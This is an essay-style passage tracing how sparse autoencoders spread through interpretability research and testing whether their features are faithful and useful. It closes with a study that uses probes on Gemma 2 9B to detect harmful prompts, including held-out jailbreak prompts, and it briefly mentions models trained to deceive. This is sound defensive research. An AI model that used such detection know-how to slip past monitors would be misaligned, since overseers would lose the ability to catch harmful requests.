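Dashboards don't show how often a latent is active on new texts that resemble its examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a latent and asked for ten more like them. If the examples all mention watermelons, the model might write about a watermelon-eating contest. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it is active. The researchers did not give the model written descriptions of the latents, because a vague description could lower a latent's score.

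Most latents did well, but among 1,347 latents with an automated interpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human raters then judged a mix of unlabeled texts, including 62 that had failed to activate their latent. They called 79% of the 62 indistinguishable from the latent's examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. The low scores were therefore mostly due to the latents rather than badly written texts.

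Those 82 latents are only 6% of the 1,347, but the test covered the easier cases. Tian and colleagues began with 10,000 latents from a Gemma Scope SAE that has about a million. They dropped nearly 8,000 that either activated too rarely or stopped activating when their own examples were shortened. Average sensitivity was also lower in wider SAEs, so training a bigger SAE is unlikely to solve the problem.

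Average scores can hide a different fault. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that a plain average counts every latent equally, whether it is active on one token in ten or one in a million. They recommended also reporting an average that weights each latent's score $a_i$ by $p_i$, the share of tokens on which it is active:

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\, a_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

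They illustrate the difference with an extreme case, shown here with realistic sizes. Suppose an SAE has 131,072 latents and reads activations with 3,584 dimensions. It has 3,584 unreadable latents, which are active on every token and do all the reconstruction. Each of the other 127,488 latents responds to one specific pair of tokens. About 97% of the latents are readable, so the plain average is high. But on a typical token, all 3,584 unreadable latents are active and at most about one readable latent is, so the weighted average is close to zero.

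Real SAEs are much better than this, but they have a milder form of the same problem. In the JumpReLU SAEs that Smith and colleagues examined, latents that activated often were harder to interpret than those that activated rarely, at every level of sparsity. They added that these frequent latents may represent something meaningful that nobody has yet worked out.

This may help explain why SAEs can look better on a dashboard than in use. Someone who browses Neuronpedia one latent at a time will mostly see rare latents, which tend to be readable, but typing in a sentence brings up the latents active on it, including the frequent ones. Smith and colleagues say that the latents active on an arbitrary sentence don't seem to correspond perfectly to crisp explanations.

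### Dashboards and the growth in late 2023

Dashboards fit the timing of adoption better than superposition theory, training without labels or low cost do. Conjecture's 2022 report had graphs of artificial data and unclear results on a language model. From October 2023, people could browse thousands of latents from a language model, and the number of posts about SAEs rose soon afterwards. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that SAEs caused a lot of excitement because they turned up things people had not expected, such as the three base64 latents. But the dashboards came out alongside new experimental results and had the backing of a well-known laboratory, so the timing alone can't show which of these mattered most.

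Dashboards helped SAEs because the latents were worth looking at. The format itself doesn't explain why researchers preferred SAEs, because anyone can build the same page for another kind of direction. Bricken and colleagues also published pages for neurons, and most neurons were unreadable. Dashboards might have helped ICA too if someone had made its directions as easy to browse.

The dashboards gave real evidence that SAEs find many directions whose strongest activations have an obvious theme. In Anthropic's one-layer model, there was also evidence that some of these directions affect the output as their labels suggest. This was enough to justify trying an SAE, and perhaps spending months improving one, but researchers still needed further tests before they could trust a label.

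## Endorsement by laboratories and mentors

Anthropic backed the first dashboards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted SAEs too. Such backing can spread a method because researchers who see a respected team choose SAEs may conclude that SAEs are worth using. Laboratories and mentors can also spread a method by providing trained SAEs, code, advice, jobs and supervision, which make the work easier whatever the recipients think of their judgement.

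### What the three laboratories contributed

| Laboratory | Signal | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2023 paper; *Scaling Monosemanticity* and Golden Gate Claude (May 2024) | Public dashboards; training advice (January and February 2024); job openings (April 2024) |
| OpenAI | June 2024 paper on GPT-4 | SAEs for GPT-2 Small; the TopK training method |
| Google DeepMind | Nanda's replication (October 2023); his team's 2024 papers | Replication code; Gemma Scope; supervision of trainees |

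The sorting is rough because most of these contributions did some of both. For example, the first item in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) was a notice of open roles in mechanistic interpretability. It offered people jobs and signaled to everyone else that the company meant to keep investing in the field.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published in July 2024, Nanda (2024) said that SAEs were his team's current focus. He offered researchers outside the laboratories early access to hundreds of SAEs for Gemma 2, because SAEs are "a pain in the ass to train". He was optimistic about the method but did not think it was "yet proven", and he wanted people to question whether SAEs did what researchers thought before the field went "too hard" on them. Anyone who knew only what his team was working on would have inferred more confidence than he expressed.

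The laboratories that supposedly set the trend also learned from others' work. Nanda's replication showed that latents that almost never activate tend to have nearly identical encoder directions. Anthropic took up this observation in its February 2024 notes on why latents die.

Apart from the dashboards and Nanda's code, the laboratories mainly provided endorsement in the autumn of 2023. Most of the practical resources came in 2024.

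### When people follow others instead of their own evidence

Economists have studied information cascades, in which people follow earlier choosers instead of their own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) defines a cascade as a situation in which a person's best choice no longer depends on their private information.

Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to adopt a method that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. They can see earlier researchers' choices but not their test results, and anyone who is undecided follows their own test. Ann goes first and adopts the method because her test is favourable. Bob's test is also favourable, so he adopts it too.

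Carol's test is unfavourable. She can work out that Bob's was favourable, because an unfavourable result would have left him undecided and he would then have rejected the method. She therefore has two favourable tests to set against her own, and her odds that the method is good are

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^2 \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} = \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 2.3$$

In a simple model of imitation, two researchers test sparse autoencoders, get good results and adopt them. A third researcher then adopts them because the first two did, even though her own test went badly. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a thousand adopters would reflect the results of only two tests.

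This can easily lead everyone to adopt a bad method. If the method is bad and each test is right 70% of the time, the first two tests are both wrong with probability 0.09 and both right with probability 0.49. If they disagree, they cancel out and the next two people start afresh. The chance that everyone adopts the bad method is therefore $0.09/(0.09+0.49)$, or about 16%. If each test is right 55% of the time, the chance rises to 40%. Weak tests were a problem for SAEs because nobody had a list of true features to check them against.

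People can agree because each of them has good evidence, so agreement alone doesn't show that a cascade has happened. If SAE researchers were in a cascade, those who got poor results from SAEs would have carried on about as often as those who got good ones. A single credible negative result would also have had a large effect, since in the example one published unfavourable test would be enough to make the next person with an unfavourable test rely on their own evidence again.

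There is little testimony of the first kind. The closest is from agarriga, who believes in SAEs even though they "did not help me at all" in his own research. He reasonably explains that he studied small recurrent networks, which he could analyse by hand. He also sat out the peak of interest in SAEs, so he is a poor example of someone who followed the crowd.

A pure cascade is unlikely. SAE researchers knew more about each other's work than Ann, Bob and Carol did, because they published results, code and trained SAEs. Newcomers could see why others had adopted the method, and could also test it themselves for a few dollars by training an SAE on GPT-2 Small.

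However, many of these tests shared a flaw. Heap and colleagues later found that SAEs can produce readable latents and high automated scores even when trained on a network that has learned nothing. A hundred people could each train an SAE, be impressed by the dashboards, and all be wrong about the same thing without copying one another. I think this explains any overconfidence more plausibly than a cascade does.

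### Mentors and trainees

agarriga also makes the most direct claim about endorsement, attributing much of the popularity of SAEs to Nanda's "charisma" and the number of "excitable young people he was mentoring". This is one participant's opinion, and his account has errors elsewhere, such as placing the team behind the Pythia paper at Conjecture, although Cunningham's affiliations were MATS and EleutherAI.

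*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", describes MATS as a key point of entry since 2021 for people who come to interpretability from outside machine learning. These newcomers probably rely on a mentor for a research topic as well as for technical help, which makes it plausible that mentoring played a large role in the adoption of sparse autoencoders.

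Bloom, for example, made his SAEs for GPT-2 Small in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, mentored by Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind and funded by two grant programmes, Manifund and Lightspeed Grants. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, he credits one of his three main training techniques to Conmy and the other two to Anthropic. His dashboards used Callum McDougall's reproduction of Anthropic's design. Bloom then gave his SAEs away, so the next group of newcomers could use them.

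Nanda also co-authored a good deal of the research. Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey cites five papers from 2024 on SAEs or close variants with Nanda as last author, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. Two came from his own team at Google DeepMind, and the other three had mostly outside co-authors. For comparison, the survey covers 18 studies dated 2024.

Trainees who already wanted to work on SAEs had a good reason to apply to Nanda, so his enthusiasm may have affected where they went more than what they studied. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Sasha Rush, a Cornell professor, who observed that people who had not yet started a PhD were the most excited about mechanistic interpretability. To tell how much Nanda influenced his trainees' choice of topic, someone would have to compare them with similar people who had other mentors.

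### SAE work that began outside the laboratories

Conjecture's report and the Pythia paper both came out before the paper by Bricken and colleagues, so the three laboratories did not start SAE research on language models. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a member of the Pythia team writes that the Pythia team and Anthropic both followed Conjecture's lead, though the writer didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. The writer also believed that each team was pleasantly surprised to learn about the other's work, which would mean that neither was copying the other's success.

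This is evidence that the method did not originate in laboratories, but mentors may have helped originate it, since Cunningham was at MATS and Sharkey supervised the paper.

The laboratories may still have influenced the work that followed. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that Anthropic's work often becomes a focus for the field, and give SAEs as their example. They credit Anthropic's 2023 paper with inspiring "a flurry of followup work" and cite 11 items, including papers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They don't mention the Pythia paper in that sentence, although it came out first and used nearly the same method.

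Anthropic's reputation could explain the difference, but so could the contents of the two papers. Anthropic's paper included blind ratings, detailed studies of single latents and thousands of dashboards to browse, while the Pythia paper was much shorter. Because the papers differed in both respects, comparing them can't separate the effect of reputation from that of quality.

Anthropic also hired people who had already chosen to work on SAEs, so the job was not what persuaded them. Cunningham, for example, kept working on SAEs there, co-authoring *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2024 and co-writing notes on training techniques in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025).

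### Two communities studying the same models

A few teams may have had so much influence partly because mechanistic interpretability was a fairly closed community. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two groups that studied language models in parallel. Natural language processing (NLP) researchers were analysing the internals of neural language models by 2016, and in 2018 they started BlackboxNLP, a workshop that quickly became popular. Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision, where Chris Olah coined the term to distinguish his work on circuits from methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision.

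Olah's group moved to language models in 2021, and its aims and methods then overlapped heavily with those of NLP researchers. But the people who followed its work mostly came from outside NLP, and many had joined the field out of concern about existential risk from AI. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their research on blogs, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed. In a group that reads the same few sites, nearly everyone hears within days what Anthropic or Nanda is working on.

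The separation also had a drawback. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that NLP researchers complained on social media about newcomers who didn't know the pre-2021 work on language models. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper failed to engage with about five years of relevant research. That paper was not about SAEs, but Saphra and Wiegreffe make a similar point about SAEs, listing work on sparse coding in NLP that goes back to 2018.

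In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that some poorly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. SAE scores turned out to have a similar weakness. Anthropic's team had checked for it in 2023, but such checks were far from routine. Closer contact with NLP researchers might have made them standard sooner.

Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the NLP side of this divide, but they credit the newer community with making interpretability popular and thank both Nanda and Olah for feedback. The groups have also moved closer together. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope paper appeared at BlackboxNLP in 2024, according to the reference list of *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025).

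### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team, one of the main endorsers of SAEs, was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". The decision followed experiments in which SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and similar disappointments elsewhere. Smith and colleagues no longer expected SAEs to be a game changer, and they speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

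agarriga calls this announcement the apparent inflection point, and says the team was stopping work on SAEs and turning to probes. That overstates the change. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs would stay in their toolkit and that other people's work on SAEs was still valuable. They could imagine returning if they found an important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the method's core problems. The new directions they named were comparing models with one another, studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

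The announcement weakened the endorsement of SAEs but had little effect on access to them. The original Gemma Scope SAEs stayed available, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. If researchers had been working on SAEs mainly because leading teams approved of them, new work should have fallen off after March 2025, even though the tools were easier to get than ever.

### Studies from 2023 to 2026

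The most recent count comes from Lamsiyah and colleagues, who sorted the 138 studies in their October 2026 survey by year and main topic. Two of their topics are shown separately here:

| Year | All studies | Design of SAEs | Speech, images and other media |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| 2025 | 53 | 12 | 1 |
| 2026, to October | 66 | 10 | 11 |

These figures show no sign of a collapse, but they are weak evidence of growth. Lamsiyah and colleagues selected the studies from 194 candidates, concentrated on work from 2024 onwards, and warn that the result is not a growth curve. They also date each study by the version they cite, often the conference version. For example, Heap and colleagues' paper on random networks first appeared in January 2025, two months before Google DeepMind's announcement, but is counted under 2026. Some of the apparent growth is therefore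 older work that took a year or more to reach a conference.

Preprints avoid much of this delay. The survey's reference list includes 20 that first appeared online in 2026, at least nine months after the announcement. At least some of the researchers behind them must have known about Google DeepMind's doubts and gone ahead anyway. They did not all do so out of enthusiasm, since one of the 20 preprints examines whether SAEs do any better than random baselines.

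Google DeepMind gave up research into SAEs themselves, and the closest category here is SAE design. The number of design studies fell slightly, from 12 in 2025 to 10 in the first nine months or so of 2026, while the total number of studies rose, so design's share fell from 23% to 15%. This fits Smith and colleagues' advice to spend less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, but it also usually happens as a method matures and more people use it than redesign it. With numbers this small, a few papers more or less would change the pattern.

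Databases of formal publications are less helpful. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a Scopus search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. The search covers the whole field rather than SAEs, and it dates from April 2025, too early to show any effect of the announcement. It also misses most of the activity, since LessWrong's index lists 97 posts on SAEs alone for 2024, up to mid-November. Later increases in formal papers may partly reflect a move from forums to conferences.

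Many of the newer papers come from NLP venues. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite more than 40 papers that the Association for Computational Linguistics published in 2025 and 2026, but only one from 2024. A survey of NLP research will favour these venues, but that applies to 2024 as well. SAEs seem to have reached many NLP researchers just as one of the method's main promoters was losing interest.

Other laboratory researchers also kept using SAEs. agarriga notes that Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced circuits through sparse latents, with an extra term for whatever the latents failed to capture. Bricken, the first author of Anthropic's 2023 paper, co-wrote a 2026 paper on crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on several models at once. Use also continued at universities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, from Peking University and two other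 Asian universities, cites the crosscoder paper and uses SAEs trained on a small Qwen model to track how reinforcement learning changed it.

The announcement may have had more effect within the original community. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists "pragmatic interpretability" as a separate research agenda and includes Nanda among the names attached to it. The agenda favours lightweight tools such as probes and steering over complete reverse-engineering. agarriga says that people now tell him SAEs don't work and imply that he should study something else, which he considers an overcorrection. If these people are relying on Google DeepMind's verdict rather than on results they have checked, the field may have begun to follow its leaders in abandoning SAEs as well as in adopting them.

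## Whether the features were faithful to the model

Anyone who wants to judge SAEs by results instead of by reputation first has to decide what the results should show. People who call an SAE faithful to a language model may mean any of these claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Reconstruction: the SAE's output is close to the real activation.
- Behaviour: the model's predictions stay the same when the SAE's output replaces the activation.
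- Units: the latents are the variables that the model itself computes with.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still change the model's behaviour, because a small error may lie in a direction that later layers are very sensitive to. Even an SAE that leaves behaviour unchanged may not have found the right units. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the SAE with one latent for each combination has no latent for any colour, yet it can reconstruct every activation exactly and so leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

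### What a loss-recovered score means

Researchers usually tested the behaviour claim with the loss-recovered score described earlier, which depends heavily on how much damage the zeros do. Suppose a model's normal loss is 3.0, and the reconstruction raises it to 3.1. If zeros would raise it to 3.5, the score is

$$1 - \frac{3.1 - 3.0}{3.5 - 3.0} = 80\%$$

If zeros would raise it to 13, the score for exactly the same damage is

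$$1 - \frac{3.1 - 3.0}{13 - 3.0} = 99\%$$

The lower figure is more typical of an SAE on one component of a layer, since the rest of the model still works when that component outputs zeros. The higher figure is more typical of an SAE on the residual stream. A score of 90% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the zeros affected the model.

The score is also an average over all tokens. If an SAE misses a feature that is present on one token in 100,000, and the mistake adds 5 to the loss there, the average loss rises by only 0.00005. Someone monitoring a model for rare, dangerous behaviour might need that feature.

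### October 2023: the evidence in Anthropic's paper

The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79% of the loss relative to setting the 512 neurons to zero. Their largest SAE, with 32 times as many latents (131,072), recovered 94.5%.

They advised readers to take these figures with "a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of features, so each further gain would need more latents than the last, and some of the latents behind the score might not be interpretable. A stricter test would replace the activations with ones predicted from the latents' written descriptions. They estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 latents on a single text of 4,096 tokens.

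The researchers tested individual latents to support the claim that the model uses them as units. Besides removing the Arabic latent, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed strength while the model continued the text. In tests of this kind, the generated text matched the latent's label. This is good evidence that the latent's direction affects the output as expected, but weaker evidence that the model treats the direction as one unit, since a bundle of smaller units could have the same effect.

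Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from different random starting weights, with its own SAE. They matched each latent in the first SAE to the latent in the second with the most similar activity. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, and the Arabic latent had a counterpart at 0.91. One pair of latents, both active on an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE*, had a correlation of 0.98 in activity but a negative correlation in their effects on output tokens. Both strongly promoted the full stop that comes next, but their effects differed on tokens that were probably already very unlikely.

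"Towards Monosemanticity" took an agnostic position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description after the fact. It leaned toward the first view, because the similarities between the two transformers suggested that features exist beyond individual models. It also conjectured that an SAE of unlimited size would return some ideal set of features. A careful reader in October 2023 could see that it was still an open question whether features are the real units of a model.

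### May 2024: a task with known variables

Because there was no list of true features to check against, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used a small task that researchers already understood. In this task, GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads detect the repeated name and its position, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The variables that matter are the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

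Makelov and colleagues used these labels to build a dictionary for comparison. Its direction for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over sentences with that recipient, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{recipient} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[x]$$

They added $u_{\text{Alex}} - u_{\text{Mary}}$ to the activation to change the recipient from Mary to Alex. They then checked whether the model predicted the same next word as it did with an activation taken from a real sentence about Alex. The predictions matched more than 80% of the time for edits to the recipient and for edits to the order of the names. Edits to the repeated name were harder to judge because the predictions often matched without any edit.

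The next test was to make the same changes by editing as few SAE latents as possible. An algorithm chose which latents to remove or add without regard to their apparent meaning, so an SAE could do well even if it divided up the task in an unexpected way. SAEs trained on general web text often needed changes to 32 or more latents before the effect was noticeable, and some edits replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. SAEs trained only on sentences from the task did better but still fell short of the labelled dictionary. For comparison, the researchers also trained task SAEs with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values, and these controlled the model about as well as the web-text SAEs.

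That last comparison is a little unfair to the web-text SAEs, because the random directions came with an encoder trained on the task's own sentences. Makelov and colleagues had also not tuned their SAEs thoroughly. The web-text SAEs still contained many latents that had clear meanings for the task and fitted the known roles of the attention heads.

One failure suggested a more basic problem with training on squared error, which rewards an SAE for capturing whatever takes up most of the activation, even if the model relies just as much on something smaller. In one attention head, the recipient's name and the repeated name mattered about equally to the answer, but the SAEs kept finding latents for recipients and very few for repeated names. Makelov and colleagues suspected that the recipient's directions had larger magnitudes there.

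Makelov, Lange and Nanda changed their conclusion in the conference version of the paper (2025). They report that Gated and TopK SAEs trained on the task were competitive with the labelled dictionary, even when an edit could change only two latents. SAEs of the original type were still markedly worse, and those trained on web text were worse again. Some of the 2024 failure therefore came from faults that newer designs fixed. But the good results came from SAEs trained for a single narrow task, while most people who downloaded an SAE wanted one that would work on any text.

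### June 2024: GPT-4 and the part an SAE misses

The experiment by Gao and colleagues described earlier was the clearest early test of the behaviour claim on a large model. When SAE reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

The part of the activation that the SAE leaves out matters little to a researcher browsing for interesting latents. But omitting it is a serious problem for a researcher trying to explain what GPT-4 can do that weaker models can't, because those abilities may depend on it.

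More training compute would not eliminate the reconstruction error. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 levels off at 9% of the error from always predicting the average activation. They had been unsure whether to expect such a floor. One possibility they raise is that activations contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that a sparse sum can't capture efficiently.

Circuit researchers responded by keeping the missing part in their calculations. Call it $e = x - \hat{x}$. To test latent $i$, they change its strength from $f_i$ to $f_i'$ and leave everything else alone, including $e$:

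$$x' = \hat{x} + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i + e = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$$

If the SAE's reconstruction error $e$ is added back and the latent's strength doesn't change, the model behaves exactly as it did before. Suppose a model's score for the right answer is 3.0, the SAE's reconstruction lowers it to 2.2, and switching off one latent as well lowers it to 1.7. Comparing 1.7 with 3.0 would attribute an effect of 1.3 to the latent, but 0.8 of that comes from the reconstruction error. If the effects add up, keeping $e$ gives a score of 2.5, and only a drop of 0.5 is attributed to the latent.

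Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend controls of this kind and cite work by Marks and colleagues on circuits of latents, which treats the SAE's errors as separate nodes. Anthropic's 2025 circuit tracing did something similar. Separate error nodes keep researchers from attributing the SAE's mistakes to a latent, but they don't explain the errors, so a circuit explains very little if most of the effect passes through them. An edited activation may also be one the model would never produce on real text.

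### January 2025: the same training with a different seed

If a model has a single set of units and SAEs recover it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights.

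Latents come out in an arbitrary order, so the researchers used a standard matching algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairs that maximized the average similarity. They matched encoder weights and decoder weights separately, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

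By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, shared 30%. Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. The latent it was matched with in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and an unrelated description.

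A possible defence is that the model has more features than the SAE has latents, so each run picks a different sample from the full list. A quick calculation tests the simplest version of this idea. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in any other run, the chance of its being absent from eight other runs would be

$$(1 - 0.42)^8 \approx 1\%$$

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, and about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. This doesn't fit the idea that each SAE samples from a list of equally findable features. Either the model has many features that any one run is unlikely to find, or many latents are accidents of a particular training run. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

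The result also depends on the type of SAE. The original SAEs, which used an L1 penalty, gave more repeatable latents than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. Earlier studies had found that smaller L1 SAEs trained on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents. Overlap rose with longer training and fell as SAEs got larger. Many early adopters may therefore have had more repeatable latents than people who later used large TopK SAEs. This would help explain why Anthropic's comparison of two small transformers had looked so encouraging, although it used a looser measure of similarity.

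Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, which fits the evidence that SAEs lack canonical units. I think an approximate decomposition is enough for exploration, because a latent that appears in only one training run may help a researcher find a real property of the model, which she can test in other ways. It isn't enough to show that the model lacks a property, since a latent missing from one run may appear in the next.

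### Early 2026: recovering known features

With artificial data, researchers choose the features themselves, so they have the list of true features that they lack for real models. Conjecture's encouraging result in 2022 came from data with twice as many features as dimensions, but researchers often give SAEs 32 times as many latents as dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs at the higher ratio, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 present at a time. They gave every SAE the correct number of latents and L0.

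When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which sets the number of active latents per batch of tokens instead of per token, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. These three types still explained roughly 67% of the variance in the activations. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features. The others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common features.

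The test was severe, because there were usually about 20 features at a time, and the uniqueness guarantee given earlier covers at most five in 100 dimensions. But TopK's near-perfect score on equally common features shows that training could find a solution, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the other types' lower scores. TopK also had the advantage of using the right $k$, which nobody knows for a real model. In another synthetic experiment, which Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, its recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when $k$ went from 20 to 50.

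Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger and more realistic test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some of the features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a more general feature is present. None of the five types of SAE they tried was perfect. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, even though their reconstruction was poor. SAEs based on matching pursuit, the repeated search described earlier, improved their reconstruction by fitting the interference between overlapping features, without learning the features themselves. This gives some support to Anthropic's choice of a weaker algorithm in 2023, though Anthropic's stated worry was slightly different.

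Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails this test has little chance of working on a real model, because they built the data to fit the theory behind SAEs. This follows only if real activations are no easier to decompose than this synthetic data. They estimate that the features in their data overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, and nobody knows whether such a model has close to that many.

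### Random directions as a baseline

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B, where the true features are unknown. They measured how well an SAE scores when part of it can't learn. In one version, they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and in another they froze the encoder weights. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

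The soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones. With JumpReLU, the soft-frozen version explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained version. With BatchTopK, it scored 0.88 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.90. The soft-frozen version also did at least as well as a trained SAE at changing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on the standard tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

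The soft limit leaves more room for learning than it may seem to. A direction at the limit has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v$$

where $r$ is the random start and $v$ is any direction at right angles to it. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, $r$ is almost at right angles to any particular feature, so training can choose $v$ to give $d$ a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a good deal about real features, and its high scores are less surprising than they look.

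The fully frozen versions are a better test of random directions, and their results were mixed. They explained only 58% and 60% of the variance. They scored around 0.6 on editing facts, against 0.72–0.74 for the trained SAE. But an SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70 on predicting a concept from the single best latent, the same as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, a few will match any concept by chance.

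Only some tests distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. Makelov and colleagues' task does, since SAEs with frozen decoders did significantly worse on it than trained SAEs of the same kind. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict against the method. Anthropic's test with shuffled weights and the work on untrained transformers had already pointed to the same problem.

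### October 2026: why recovery fails, and what an edit can prove

In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues give several reasons why an SAE may fail to recover a feature. It may assume the wrong kind of structure, for example single directions when the feature is a circle. It may allow too few or too many active latents, or the training text may contain too few examples of a rare concept. The one-step encoder may also fail to find the best code even when the directions are right. Because a failed search could have any of these causes, Lamsiyah and colleagues advise researchers to test one suspected cause at a time while keeping the other conditions the same.

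Even when a latent seems to track a concept and editing it changes the output as expected, the model may not use it. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a counterexample from Makelov and co-authors, which can be illustrated with a made-up activation of two numbers, $(a, b)$. The first number, $a$, is 1 for positive text and −1 for negative text, but has no effect on the output. The second, $b$, is normally 0, but changing it changes the output. A latent along the direction $(1, 1)$ would track sentiment through $a$, and editing it would change the output through $b$, even though the model makes its actual decision about sentiment somewhere else.

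A researcher now tests the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ by copying its value from a positive text, $(1, 0)$, into a negative one, $(-1, 0)$. This adds $(1, 1)$ to the negative text's activation, giving $(0, 1)$, and the output changes because $b$ has moved. The direction predicts sentiment and an edit along it controls the output, but the model never used that route until the researcher intervened. A researcher can also make the reverse mistake, because switching off a feature that the model does use may have no visible effect if another part of the model does the same job.

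### Which claims had support

When adoption accelerated in the autumn of 2023, a one-layer model had provided partial evidence that reconstructions preserved a model's behaviour. The evidence from a deeper model was weaker, since the Pythia team's reconstructions had made it noticeably worse at predicting text. The evidence that latents were the units a model uses consisted of a few carefully studied latents and their counterparts in a second small model. This justified more research, but not treating a list of latents as a list of what a model represents.

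By October 2026, researchers had much better evidence that SAEs can reconstruct most of an activation, but they also knew that the remainder can matter a great deal to a large model's behaviour. The strong form of the units claim, that training an SAE recovers the model's own list of features, now looks wrong for the SAEs people use. A weaker form, that some latents pick out directions that affect a model's output as their labels suggest, has held up better. Researchers still have to test whether this is true of any particular latent.

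## Whether the features were useful, and whether the bet was reasonable

An SAE that describes a model badly could still be useful, for example for detecting harmful requests. To find out, researchers have to compare the SAE with the best simpler method on a task that matters to people with no interest in interpretability. Few did this before 2025. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) listed three earlier papers in which SAEs had helped with such a task and knew of only two in which they had not.

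### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B because success was easy to measure, other people cared about the task, and they thought SAEs might have an edge. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is extra text meant to get a model to comply, and the test set used jailbreaks that were absent from the training set. The researchers also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests only to repeat a harmful text in capitals. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the jailbreak worked.

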